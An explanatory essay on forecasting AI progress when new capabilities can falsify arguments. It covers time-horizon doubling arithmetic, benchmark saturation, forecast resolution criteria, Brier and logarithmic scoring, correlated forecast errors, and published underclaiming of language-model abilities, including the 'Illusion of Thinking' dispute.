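# Forecasting AI progress when new capabilities can make current arguments obsolete

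## Arguments that depend on what AI systems can do

Many arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) depend on a capability premise, which is a claim about what AI systems can or cannot do at the time of writing. A new system can make this premise false, sometimes within months. The argument then stops supporting its conclusion, even though nobody has found a mistake in the reasoning. Forecasts of AI progress help estimate how long such an argument will hold.

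A software firm that is deciding whether to let an AI system run projects unattended might reason as follows:

- No AI system completes as many as half of the software projects that would take a skilled engineer 40 hours.
- The firm's contracts make it pay its clients for every project that fails.
- A firm that pays for failures should not leave a project to a system that fails at such projects more often than it succeeds.
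- Therefore the firm should not leave 40-hour projects to an AI system.

Only the claim about 40-hour projects concerns capability. The contracts are an institutional fact, which the clients and the firm's lawyers can change whatever happens in AI. The claim about what a firm should do is a value judgement about acceptable risk. The release of a better model may suddenly make the capability claim false, but it doesn't change the contracts, the value judgement or the logic that connects the premises to the conclusion.

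A valid argument can become unsound when a new AI capability makes one of its premises false, but it remains valid because its form does not change. People often call such an argument "no longer valid", which is a mistake in logic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a valid argument as one whose form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are all true. One of the encyclopedia's examples takes the premises "all toasters are items made of gold" and "all items made of gold are time-travel devices" and concludes that all toasters are time-travel devices. The argument is valid even though its premises are false. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. Even after the capability premise has failed, the firm might still do well to keep an engineer in charge for reasons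 such as security or training.

Evidence for a capability premise is usually inductive. Testers try the available systems on a task, the systems fail, and the testers infer that systems of this kind cannot do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* illustrates this pattern with a thousand white swans, which make "all swans are white" likely without guaranteeing it. If no system passed the firm's test in January 2026, that will still be true in 2030. But any conclusion about systems in 2030 also requires the premise that nothing relevant has changed since the test, and that premise can become false. Dating the evidence does not remove the need for this premise, though it does show the reader where the argument is weak.

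An expiry condition is an observable result that would show a capability premise to be false. For the firm, it would be a system that completes half of a representative set of 40-hour projects. Planners have long used something similar. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), from the American policy research organisation RAND, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had forgotten they were making. Under this method, planners identify the assumptions that are both "load-bearing" (the plan depends on them) and vulnerable, and attach "signposts" to them, which warn that an assumption may be weakening. An expiry condition is stricter, because observing it shows that the premise is false.

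### How a capability premise fails

Most premises about what AI systems can do rely on some measurement. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. It is saturated when scores are so high that it no longer separates stronger systems from weaker ones. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The research non-profit METR estimates time horizons mainly from software tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the figure describes the difficulty of a task, not how long a system can work alone.

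An argument that relies on AI systems being unable to do something can fail simply because they become able to do it. In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured at 50% success was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In early March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that the model's successor, released two and a half months after it, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The premise that AI systems' horizons were below eight hours was therefore correct in January but, based on the central estimate, false by March.

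A premise can also lose its support when a capability exceeds what the tests can measure, because nobody can then tell whether the premise is still true. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its results that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was then using. The firm's limit is 40 hours, so a system could have met the expiry condition without those tasks revealing it. Cotra gives the range of uncertainty around the 12-hour estimate as 5.3 to 66 hours, so the firm's premise could be safe for some time or could already have failed. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal essay by a METR researcher, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The essay predicts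 that if progress continues at its current rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in leading systems by mid-2027.

Many language-model benchmarks do not clearly separate the leading models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 of them. For each, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's expected statistical error. They turned this ratio, R, into an index, exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the leading models are too close to tell apart. The index was 0.7 or higher on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, which means that the gap was less than about 0.6 of its standard error. The count of 29 depends on how that error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of test questions in place of the number itself, so that very large benchmarks would not dominate.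 Using the full number hardly changed the ranking of benchmarks, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five bands.

A saturated benchmark is not enough to establish whether models have the capability it tests. Akhtar and colleagues argue that near-perfect scores on a good test can mean that models have mastered the task. Such scores can also hide real weaknesses if the test was too small or too shallow. Faulty tests can also make models look less capable than they are. According to Akhtar and colleagues, OpenAI found that many often-failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, had checks that rejected working solutions. A plateau on such a benchmark would seem to support a false claim that models can't do the task.

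Developers also stop using old tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came without scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Several leading models had already passed 90 on MMLU. The study adds that a developer may leave out a test because of cost or marketing, so a missing score is weak evidence of saturation. Whatever the reason, anyone whose argument relies on MMLU has no new results to check it against.

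Finally, another kind of system can replace the one an argument is about. The premise is then still true of the old system but no longer relevant to the decision. Akhtar and colleagues describe benchmarks on which the leading models have similarly low scores, which they call stagnation. They note that such a benchmark can become informative again when a new kind of system appears, such as models that reason at length or use tools. A claim that "language models cannot do this" may have been a claim about models without tools, whether or not its author realised it.

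Published research is especially likely to cover AI models that have since been replaced. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,343 medical papers on generative AI, in which the newest model tested was a median of 14.2 months old at publication, and 94% of the papers examined models that already had newer releases. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) found a typical age of about nine months in a smaller, hand-picked set of 40 records. The turnover is also getting faster. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked scientists' use of 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers and found that each later year of release was associated with a 23% shorter life in scientific use. At that rate, a model would be used for less than half as long as one released three years earlier.

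*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* separates historical measurement from current inference. A 500-day-old study can remain the authority on what happened in its own experiment, but even a 20-day-old benchmark result may already mislead if the paper presents it as a finding about "AI" in general. The problem arises when a conclusion about the present relies on evidence from a system that people have stopped using.

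### Working out an expiry date

If a capability premise sets a threshold on a quantity that grows steadily, its expiry date is a matter of arithmetic. Let H₀ be the longest time horizon now, and let d be the number of months it takes to double. After t months the horizon is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

The premise fails when the horizon reaches the threshold K. Setting H(t) equal to K, dividing by H₀ and taking logarithms to base 2 leaves

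t = d × log₂(K/H₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the present level and the threshold, and multiplying by d turns doublings into months.

For the firm, K is 40 hours. If H₀ is 5 hours, the leading figure of January 2026, which newer models have since passed, then K/H₀ is 8, or three doublings. At a doubling time of seven months, close to the pace of 2019 to 2025, the premise holds for 21 months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that pace, the premise holds for 10.8 months.

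The time until expiry is proportional to d but depends only on the logarithm of K, so a more cautious threshold delays expiry less than one might expect. Raising the limit from 40 hours to 80 adds one doubling, and raising it tenfold, to 400 hours, adds about 3.3 doublings, which is only one more year at the faster pace.

The firm does not know the doubling time d, but it can assign probabilities to several values. For example, it might assign a probability of one half to five months and one quarter each to 3.6 months and seven months.

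| Doubling time d | Probability | Premise fails after | Holds at 12 months? | Holds at 18 months? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1/4 | 10.8 months | no | no |
| 5 months | 1/2 | 15 months | yes | no |
| 7 months | 1/4 | 21 months | yes | yes |

Adding up the rows in which the premise still holds, the firm gets a 75% chance that it holds at 12 months and a 25% chance at 18. If the firm had instead used the average of the three doubling times, 5.15 months, as a single best guess, it would have put the expiry date at about fifteen and a half months. The argument would then have seemed safe for a year, despite a 25% chance of failing by then.

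The argument also depends on its other premises. Suppose the firm is 80% confident that in a year its contracts will still require it to pay for failures, and it treats the value judgement as settled. If the contract and capability premises are independent, the probability that both hold at 12 months is 0.75 × 0.80, or 60%. At 18 months, with the same confidence in the contracts, the probability is 20%.

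### What the sum assumes

The formula assumes steady growth, but horizons jump when a developer releases a model, as they did from five hours to about 12 in early 2026. A premise can therefore fail months before a smooth curve would cross the threshold. The growth rate can also change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up. If the first doubling took five months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the firm's three doublings would take about 13.5 months (5 + 4.5 + 4.05) instead of 15.

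Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that tasks which take people between two and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI systems. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend in the estimates, but their result weakens the reason for expecting the next three doublings of the time horizon to take as long as the last three.

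The formula also assumes a measurable threshold. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, varied how METR handles human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error in the starting horizon, H₀, therefore matters more to the firm than an error in the doubling time, d. If d is five months, a 10% error in d moves the expiry date by a month and a half, while an error of a factor of 2.3 in H₀ moves it by 1.2 doublings, or six months.

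A larger doubt is whether a horizon measured on test tasks carries over to the firm's own projects. METR describes its tasks as self-contained and well specified, closer to what a newly hired contractor could do than to the work of somebody who knows the project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on benchmark tasks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times as long as the one for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one for Google's. The benchmark horizon is an estimate converted from a general index of AI capability, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 25 months at a doubling time of five months, which is more than the spread between the firm's fastest and slowest cases. A firm that cares about its own projects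 should write its expiry condition in terms of those projects, even if that makes the date harder to calculate.

Multiplying 75% by 80% assumes that the premises are independent, which is doubtful here. Clients who have seen AI systems finish week-long projects may well agree to different contracts, so the two premises would tend to fail together. The probability that both hold would then be above 60%, and it would reach 75% if the contracts changed only in cases where the capability had arrived. A theorem that Adams and Levine stated in 1975 covers the worst case. The probability that the conclusion of a valid argument is false cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities that its premises are false. The firm's premises have a 25% and a 20% chance of being false, so its conclusion is at least 55% likely however the two are related. It may be much likelier if the firm has other reasons to keep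 an engineer in charge.

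## How to state a forecast and how it is scored

A forecast about a capability premise is useful only if people can later agree on whether it came true. "AI will soon do research" fails this requirement because it has no date and nobody knows what counts as doing research. Someone who believes it and someone who doesn't could both feel confirmed by the same events. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, complains that people with confident opinions about AI often state them too vaguely to check. They say that AIs can never reason, which nobody can refute, instead of making a testable claim, such as that an AI system will never beat a human at Go.

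A forecast with a date can still be hard to score. In October 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it plausible that the company would have an "intern-level" AI research assistant by September 2026. That September, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal, as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. A reprint by Ammon News (2026) includes OpenAI's definition of the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition has no success rate or fixed set of tasks, and OpenAI both set the goal and judged the result. OpenAI may well be right, but two outsiders who had bet against each other on the goal in 2025 could still disagree about who won.

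### Turning a sentence into a question

Resolution criteria are the rules, fixed in advance, that decide how a forecast question came out. With such rules, the vague sentence might become:

> Will METR or the UK AI Security Institute report before 1 January 2029 (UTC) that an AI system, working without human help, completed at least half of a set of 50 or more machine-learning research tasks? Every task must have taken skilled researchers between two and five working days. The system may use any tools, but its developer must not have trained it on the tasks or their solutions. One passing result is enough. If neither organisation runs such a test in time, the question is void.

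This wording follows most of the advice in the forecasting platform Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*. Under the guidelines, question writers should define their terms, name an authoritative source, think through edge cases and say what happens if the source stops publishing. They should also apply the psychologist Philip Tetlock's "clairvoyance test" by checking that someone who could see the future could say definitively whether the criteria had been met. Metaculus gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as one example of a question that does poorly on this test.

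Forecasting questions that look careful can still be badly specified. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would "regularly sell" cultured meat. Near the end of 2021, the bettors needed an arbiter because they had never defined "regularly" or "restaurant". Clear criteria can also fail to capture what a question is meant to ask. In another example from the paper, North Korea launched a missile by the deadline, but the official answer was "no" because the question required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never gave it.

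The answer may also depend on something other than the capability. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, uses the example of when an AI system will beat humans at Angry Birds. Few researchers seemed interested in the game's yearly AI competition, so the answer depended mostly on whether anyone with enough money and skill would try. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, Angry Birds was the only miss among the 90% intervals a panel of AI experts gave in 2016. The research question above has a similar weakness, because tests with tasks this long are expensive. Voiding the question if nobody runs the test at least keeps a lack of money from counting as evidence about AI.

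When Cotra scored her forecasts for 2026 in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the wording of one made it hard to score. In January she had given AI systems about a 20% chance of writing, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal could publish. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs, but several people told her that the agents still couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper. Cotra concluded that AI had beaten the forecast "in spirit" but that the literal result was ambiguous. She also notes that she chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI too. A set of well-specified questions can therefore make progress on work that is harder to define look faster than it is.

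### Scoring a probability

A yes-or-no question needs one probability, such as 60% for the research question. A question about when something will happen needs a distribution, such as a 30% chance that a system first passes in 2027, 30% in 2028, 25% in 2029 or 2030, and 15% later or never. The first two figures add up to the same 60%, and a planner with a different deadline can use the distribution to find the probability that a system passes by then.

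One natural way to score forecasts rewards exaggeration, as Zhang and Ding explain in *Scoring Rules*. It gives a forecast of probability p a score of p points if the event happens and 1 − p if it doesn't. A person who believes there is a 60% chance of snow can then expect 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points for saying so, but 0.6 points for claiming to be certain it will snow.

Weather forecasters knew this problem well. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described colleagues who felt pushed into "hedging" or "playing the system", and proposed a score that would give them no reason to. Its usual form for a yes-or-no question is now

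(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Certainty scores 0 when right and 1 when wrong, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for both outcomes, so its values are twice as large.

To see why honesty pays, suppose that a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)². Otherwise the score is p². The expected score is therefore

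q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster's report affects only the term (p − q)², which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. Someone who believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for 90% and 0.30 for 100%. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule strictly proper when only reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score.

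The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, so it is never above zero, and higher is better. The expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q, where the expected score is highest. The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most in how they treat extreme confidence. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets the worst possible Brier score of 1, but a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which keeps their average at minus infinity however well they forecast afterward.

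Suppose that two forecasters, Ana and Ben, answer five questions:

| Question | Outcome | Ana | Ana's Brier score | Ben | Ben's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 80% | 0.04 | 99% | 0.0001 |
| 2 | yes | 70% | 0.09 | 99% | 0.0001 |
| 3 | no | 30% | 0.09 | 1% | 0.0001 |
| 4 | yes | 60% | 0.16 | 99% | 0.0001 |
| 5 | no | 20% | 0.04 | 99% | 0.9801 |
| Average | | | 0.084 | | 0.196 |

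Ben did better than Ana on four of the five questions but has the worse average because of the fifth. His Brier score is still better than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 50% every time, but his average logarithmic score of −0.93 is worse than the −0.69 he would have got that way. Ana's average logarithmic score is −0.33. Because the scoring rule determines whether Ben did better than constant 50% answers, a contest should announce its rule before anyone answers.

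Strict propriety also assumes that judges record outcomes correctly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the logarithmic score when judges record the wrong answer at a fixed rate η and true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecasters then score better if they never go below 2η/(1 + 2η) or above one minus that value. If 2% of the recorded answers are wrong, the limits are about 4% and 96%. Careless resolution therefore discourages forecasters from reporting very high or very low probabilities, even when those probabilities are correct.

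### Calibration, sharpness and coverage

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier checked, it rained only half of the time when the forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more. Forecasts can also be too cautious. In 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch found signs of this in AI forecasting agents, including one built on Claude Opus 4.6.

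A forecast can be well calibrated without being informative. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about who will win. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster's calibration looks worse, since one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, but the forecast is much more useful. The Brier score favours the second forecast, at 0.0085 against 0.0099.

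The first forecaster lacks sharpness, which is how concentrated a forecast is on particular outcomes. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, argue that forecasts should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

A forecaster's 90% credible intervals are calibrated if they contain the true value about 90% of the time, a rate called coverage. Anyone can achieve high coverage with very wide intervals, so Gneiting and Raftery recommend a score that also counts width. For a 90% interval, the penalty is the interval's width plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. Suppose Ana's 90% interval for the longest AI time horizon on some future date is 50 to 250 hours, and Ben's is 90 to 110. If the true value is 100 hours, Ana's penalty is 200 and Ben's is 20. If it is 150 hours, Ana's penalty is still 200,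 but Ben's is 20 + 20 × 40, or 820.

Carlini's survey included many such intervals. In November 2024 he asked readers of his website about 30 questions on the state of AI in 2027 and 2030. About half were yes-or-no questions, which readers answered with a probability. For the others, they gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. For example, they estimated what share of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest.

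Carlini (2025) examined readers' forecasts before any of the outcomes were known. On the programming question, their ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could contain the correct answer, whereas about 90% would have if the readers were well calibrated. A range of 0% to 100% was certain to be correct, but few readers gave one that wide. Some set their upper limit below 50%, a level Carlini thinks AI had probably already passed when they answered. He found the same overconfidence across the survey, both among people who expected very little from AI and among those who expected mass unemployment.

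The readers' ranges exclude each other on question after question, which means that many of the ranges were too narrow. Bad luck could explain why many good forecasters missed on a single question, but it can't explain why their ranges exclude each other. We can't tell from the replies which readers were wrong, and people who read Carlini's website and choose to fill in a survey may not be typical of anyone else.

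### Comparing a forecast with a baseline

A score means little by itself because some questions are easier than others. Brier therefore compared forecasters with a baseline, the score of someone with no skill. In one set of ten forecasts, it rained three times. The forecasters scored 0.19 on his doubled scale, while a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, so their error was about 55% lower. Statisticians call this fraction a skill score. It is zero for a forecast that only matches the baseline and one for a perfect forecast.

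AI forecasts need at least two baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". Suppose that the best score on a benchmark is 40%, up 20 points over the past year. A forecaster predicts 65% for next year, and the result is 70%. The forecaster misses by five points and "no change" by 30. Simply extending the trend would have given 60%, a miss of ten. The forecast therefore beat "no change" by 25 points, but only five of those came from the forecaster's own judgement.

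The harder baseline to beat varies by subject. Carlini considers "things will stay the same" a good guess for unemployment. On programming, readers who assumed no change already had an outdated view of what models could do, especially if they had last tried one in early 2023.

Averages over different sets of questions are also hard to compare. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, found that Metaculus forecasts about AI had an average log score of 0.70, which was better than chance but well below the platform's overall average of 2.17. The people forecasting AI may have been less skilled, or their questions may have been harder. Even within one set, an average can hide skill at forecasting rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. Perfect foresight on the rare events lowers the average Brier score to about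 0.125. A forecaster with no insight into the rare events can reach about 0.1 by improving moderately on the 50% questions, from 0.25 to 0.15.

### Why AI forecasts give few independent tests

Errors in AI forecasts tend to be correlated, so twenty questions about AI test a forecaster less thoroughly than twenty independent questions would. If progress is faster than expected, scores on mathematics, programming and science benchmarks may all be high, and a cautious forecaster will miss on most of them. A single belief may also influence many of a person's forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at a survey in which about half of the questions concerned benchmarks related to AI research and development. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development soon might give high forecasts on all of these.

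A standard formula shows how much information this costs. If the errors on n questions all have the same variance, and any two of them have correlation r, the variance of the average error is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of one error. With independent errors it would be 1/n times. The n questions are therefore worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. For 20 questions with a correlation of 0.5, this is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Adding more questions of the same kind barely helps, because the value can never exceed 1/r, which here is two. Checking whether a forecaster's 70% events really happen 70% of the time and not 60% takes more than 80 independent questions, if the gap is to be twice the standard error. No number of questions with a correlation of 0.5 would be enough.

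Nobody knows the correlation, and it is probably lower between unlike tasks. By August 2026, Cotra found mathematics well ahead of her forecasts, while video and logistics, such as planning a wedding, were roughly on track. With a correlation of 0.1, 20 questions would provide about as much information as seven independent ones. Forecasters can make their record more informative by covering different kinds of work and by making new forecasts in different years, when the surprises may differ.

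### When a contest rewards gambling

Shared causes also create a problem for contests. Under a proper score, honest forecasts give the best expected score, but a contestant who only wants to come first may do better by gambling. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the chance that each was correct.

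They illustrate this with a hidden coin. If it lands heads, every event in a long series has a two-thirds chance of happening. If it lands tails, every event has a one-third chance. An honest contestant who can't see the coin gives every event 50%. One gambler bets on heads and always says two-thirds, and another bets on tails and always says one-third. Their expected logarithmic scores per event are:

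| Contestant | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says two-thirds | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| Says one-third | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| Says one-half | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest contestant has the best average but, given enough events, will almost certainly come second to one of the gamblers. In a contest about AI, the hidden coin could be whether progress speeds up, and the winner could be whoever assumed it would. Judges who hire the winner may be rewarding a lucky guess. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with a new starting date, so that one guess can't decide every round.

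### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. It is useful for arguments with a capability premise, because it separates how likely the capability is from what would follow if it arrived. Let C be the event that an AI system passes the research test by the deadline, and let H be some serious harm in the following years. Then

P(H) = P(H|C)P(C) + P(H|not C)P(not C)

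where P(H|C) is the probability of the harm given that a system passes. Suppose that an analyst puts the probability of harm at 4% if a system passes and 1% if none does, and gives a 25% chance that one will. The overall probability is 0.04 × 0.25 + 0.01 × 0.75, or 1.75%. If a system then passes, P(C) rises to 100% and the probability of harm to 4%. It has more than doubled, although the analyst's view of what the capability would lead to has not changed.

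Writing forecasts this way also makes it easier to notice when they conflict. Most of Carlini's respondents doubted that AI would make non-experts much better at causing harm, yet most also gave damage figures above a few billion dollars. Carlini supposed that they must expect experts to cause the damage. A conditional forecast is harder to score than an ordinary one, however, because only one of its conditions will occur. If a system passes, nobody will learn whether 1% was a good estimate for the case where none did.

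A reckless investment boom could produce the figures of 4% and 1% even if the capability doesn't cause the harm. Suppose the harm has a 5% chance during a boom and no chance otherwise, whether or not a system passes the test. Suppose also that a boom occurs in 80% of the cases in which a system passes and in 20% of the cases in which none does. The conditional probabilities are then 0.8 × 5% = 4% and 0.2 × 5% = 1%. If a government stopped every system from passing without affecting the boom, the overall risk would stay at 1.75% rather than fall to 1%.

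## Published claims about what language models cannot do

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argued that natural language processing researchers often "underclaim", making the best systems look much less capable than they are. The paper appeared at a leading computational linguistics conference in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Underclaiming often starts with a true result. For example, a researcher tests a model in 2017 and finds that it fails, and in 2020 another author cites the test as evidence about "current systems". By then the phrase refers to newer models, and nobody has repeated the test on them, so the claim may be false.

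### Old results and new models

Bowman's main example is a 2017 experiment by Jia and Liang on SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short passages. They used a simple algorithm to add misleading text to the passages, which fooled many leading models but not people. The best model they tested scored 81 out of 100 on the original questions and 39 on one of the altered sets. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 89 and 69.

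Later papers kept citing the 2017 result without saying which models it was about. An award-winning 2020 paper by Linzen used it to support a claim about "current deep learning systems". The altered passages still lowered XLNet's score by 20 points, compared with 42 for the 2017 model, but readers of the later papers had no way to know that the drop had halved. Bowman knew of no results on this test from the best models of 2021. He notes that researchers tend to replicate successes with each new generation of models, but not failures.

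Publication lag makes this worse. Bowman randomly sampled ten of a 2021 conference's papers analysing language models trained on large amounts of text. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, which Google had released in 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years, compared with about two years at another conference later that year.

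Ten papers are a small sample, but the lag persists. The medical papers mentioned earlier had a median lag of about 14 months, which is shorter than three years, but the fields are too different for this to show a trend. Models also improve faster now. In 14 months, the time horizon doubles about twice at the older pace and nearly four times at the latest pace.

Researchers sometimes have good reasons to test older models. Careful analysis takes time, and they may want to reproduce an effect that others have found. They may also need access that newer models don't offer. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (October 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that February, because its written reasoning was visible.

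Studies of an old model can give a very misleading picture of what language models can do. On a small test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model with a nearly identical design, reached 96%. Researchers could have run most of their BERT analyses on DeBERTa without changing their methods. Anyone who reviews studies of this kind will compare the newest models' successes with older models' failures, and may wrongly conclude that the successes are not real.

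A low score on an adversarial test set is poor evidence that language models lack an ability. To build one, people search for questions that a particular model gets wrong and keep only those. That model then scores zero however good it is, and similar models will also do badly. Bowman points out that one could build such a set against a careful human, because people disagree about the right answer to many language questions.

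### Claims about what is impossible in principle

Some claims about what language models cannot do do not depend on any test. In 2020 Bender and Koller argued that training a system only to predict text "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". They define form as the words and their arrangement, and meaning as the relation between words and something outside language. They argue that a system that has encountered only form has no access to anything outside language, so it cannot learn that relation.

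Bowman finds Bender and Koller's argument convincing under some definitions of "meaning", but not all. No benchmark score could refute the argument. Even a model that translates perfectly, using a rich internal model of the world, would have no access to meaning in their sense if it built that world model from text alone. The argument therefore does not predict that such a model will translate badly.

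Other authors drew such predictions from Bender and Koller's argument anyway. One paper cited it as evidence that models exploit biased patterns in tests instead of understanding language. Another used it to motivate a new training technique. But the technique trained the model on form alone, so if Bender and Koller are right, it could not have solved the problem they describe.

Better test scores cannot make an argument about what models cannot do in principle obsolete, but a new kind of system can. Bender and Koller's argument covers models trained only on text, so it does not settle what a model can learn if its developers also train it on images, as many now do.

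### Why researchers understate what models can do

Bowman presents underclaiming partly as an overreaction to hype. A reader of his draft replied that academics in many fields understate existing work, even where there is no hype to fight. Researchers with a new method have an incentive to make earlier methods look bad. One of the papers Bowman criticised cited the SQuAD failures as a problem that its own model would fix, which is hard to explain as an attempt to lower expectations of AI. Other authors may have copied an old description. Bowman largely agreed and conceded that his hype explanation was a little too charitable. If the reader is right, underclaiming will continue even when nobody is worried about hype, and reviewers should check the age of the models a paper compares itself with.

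Bowman also warns that overclaiming remains harmful. He cites the claim in a well-known 2018 paper that machine translation had reached human parity, which later studies found to be severely overstated. Such claims can lead people to use systems that are not ready. People can also be unprepared for systems that work if researchers underclaim, and those researchers can lose credibility with companies that see the systems working.

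### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a negative result that drew far more attention than most. They tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They used four puzzles that they could make gradually harder, because mathematics benchmarks may have leaked into the models' training data. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks between pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Another was River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

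Shojaee and colleagues tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, running each puzzle 25 times at each size and checking every move with a simulator. Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments), and no model could run code. On easy puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, but on hard puzzles the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were well below their token limits. Giving them the solution algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

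Marcus went further in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, using a result about four puzzles to make a forecast about a whole technology. He wrote that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching artificial general intelligence "seem truly remote" if they can't solve a puzzle that a program solved in 1957.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the experiments were at fault. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted the models' answers to those puzzles as failures. Long Hanoi solutions would also not fit in the output, since 15 disks need roughly 330,000 tokens at about ten tokens per move. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. He also had to correct his first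 version, which had overestimated how many tokens the models needed.

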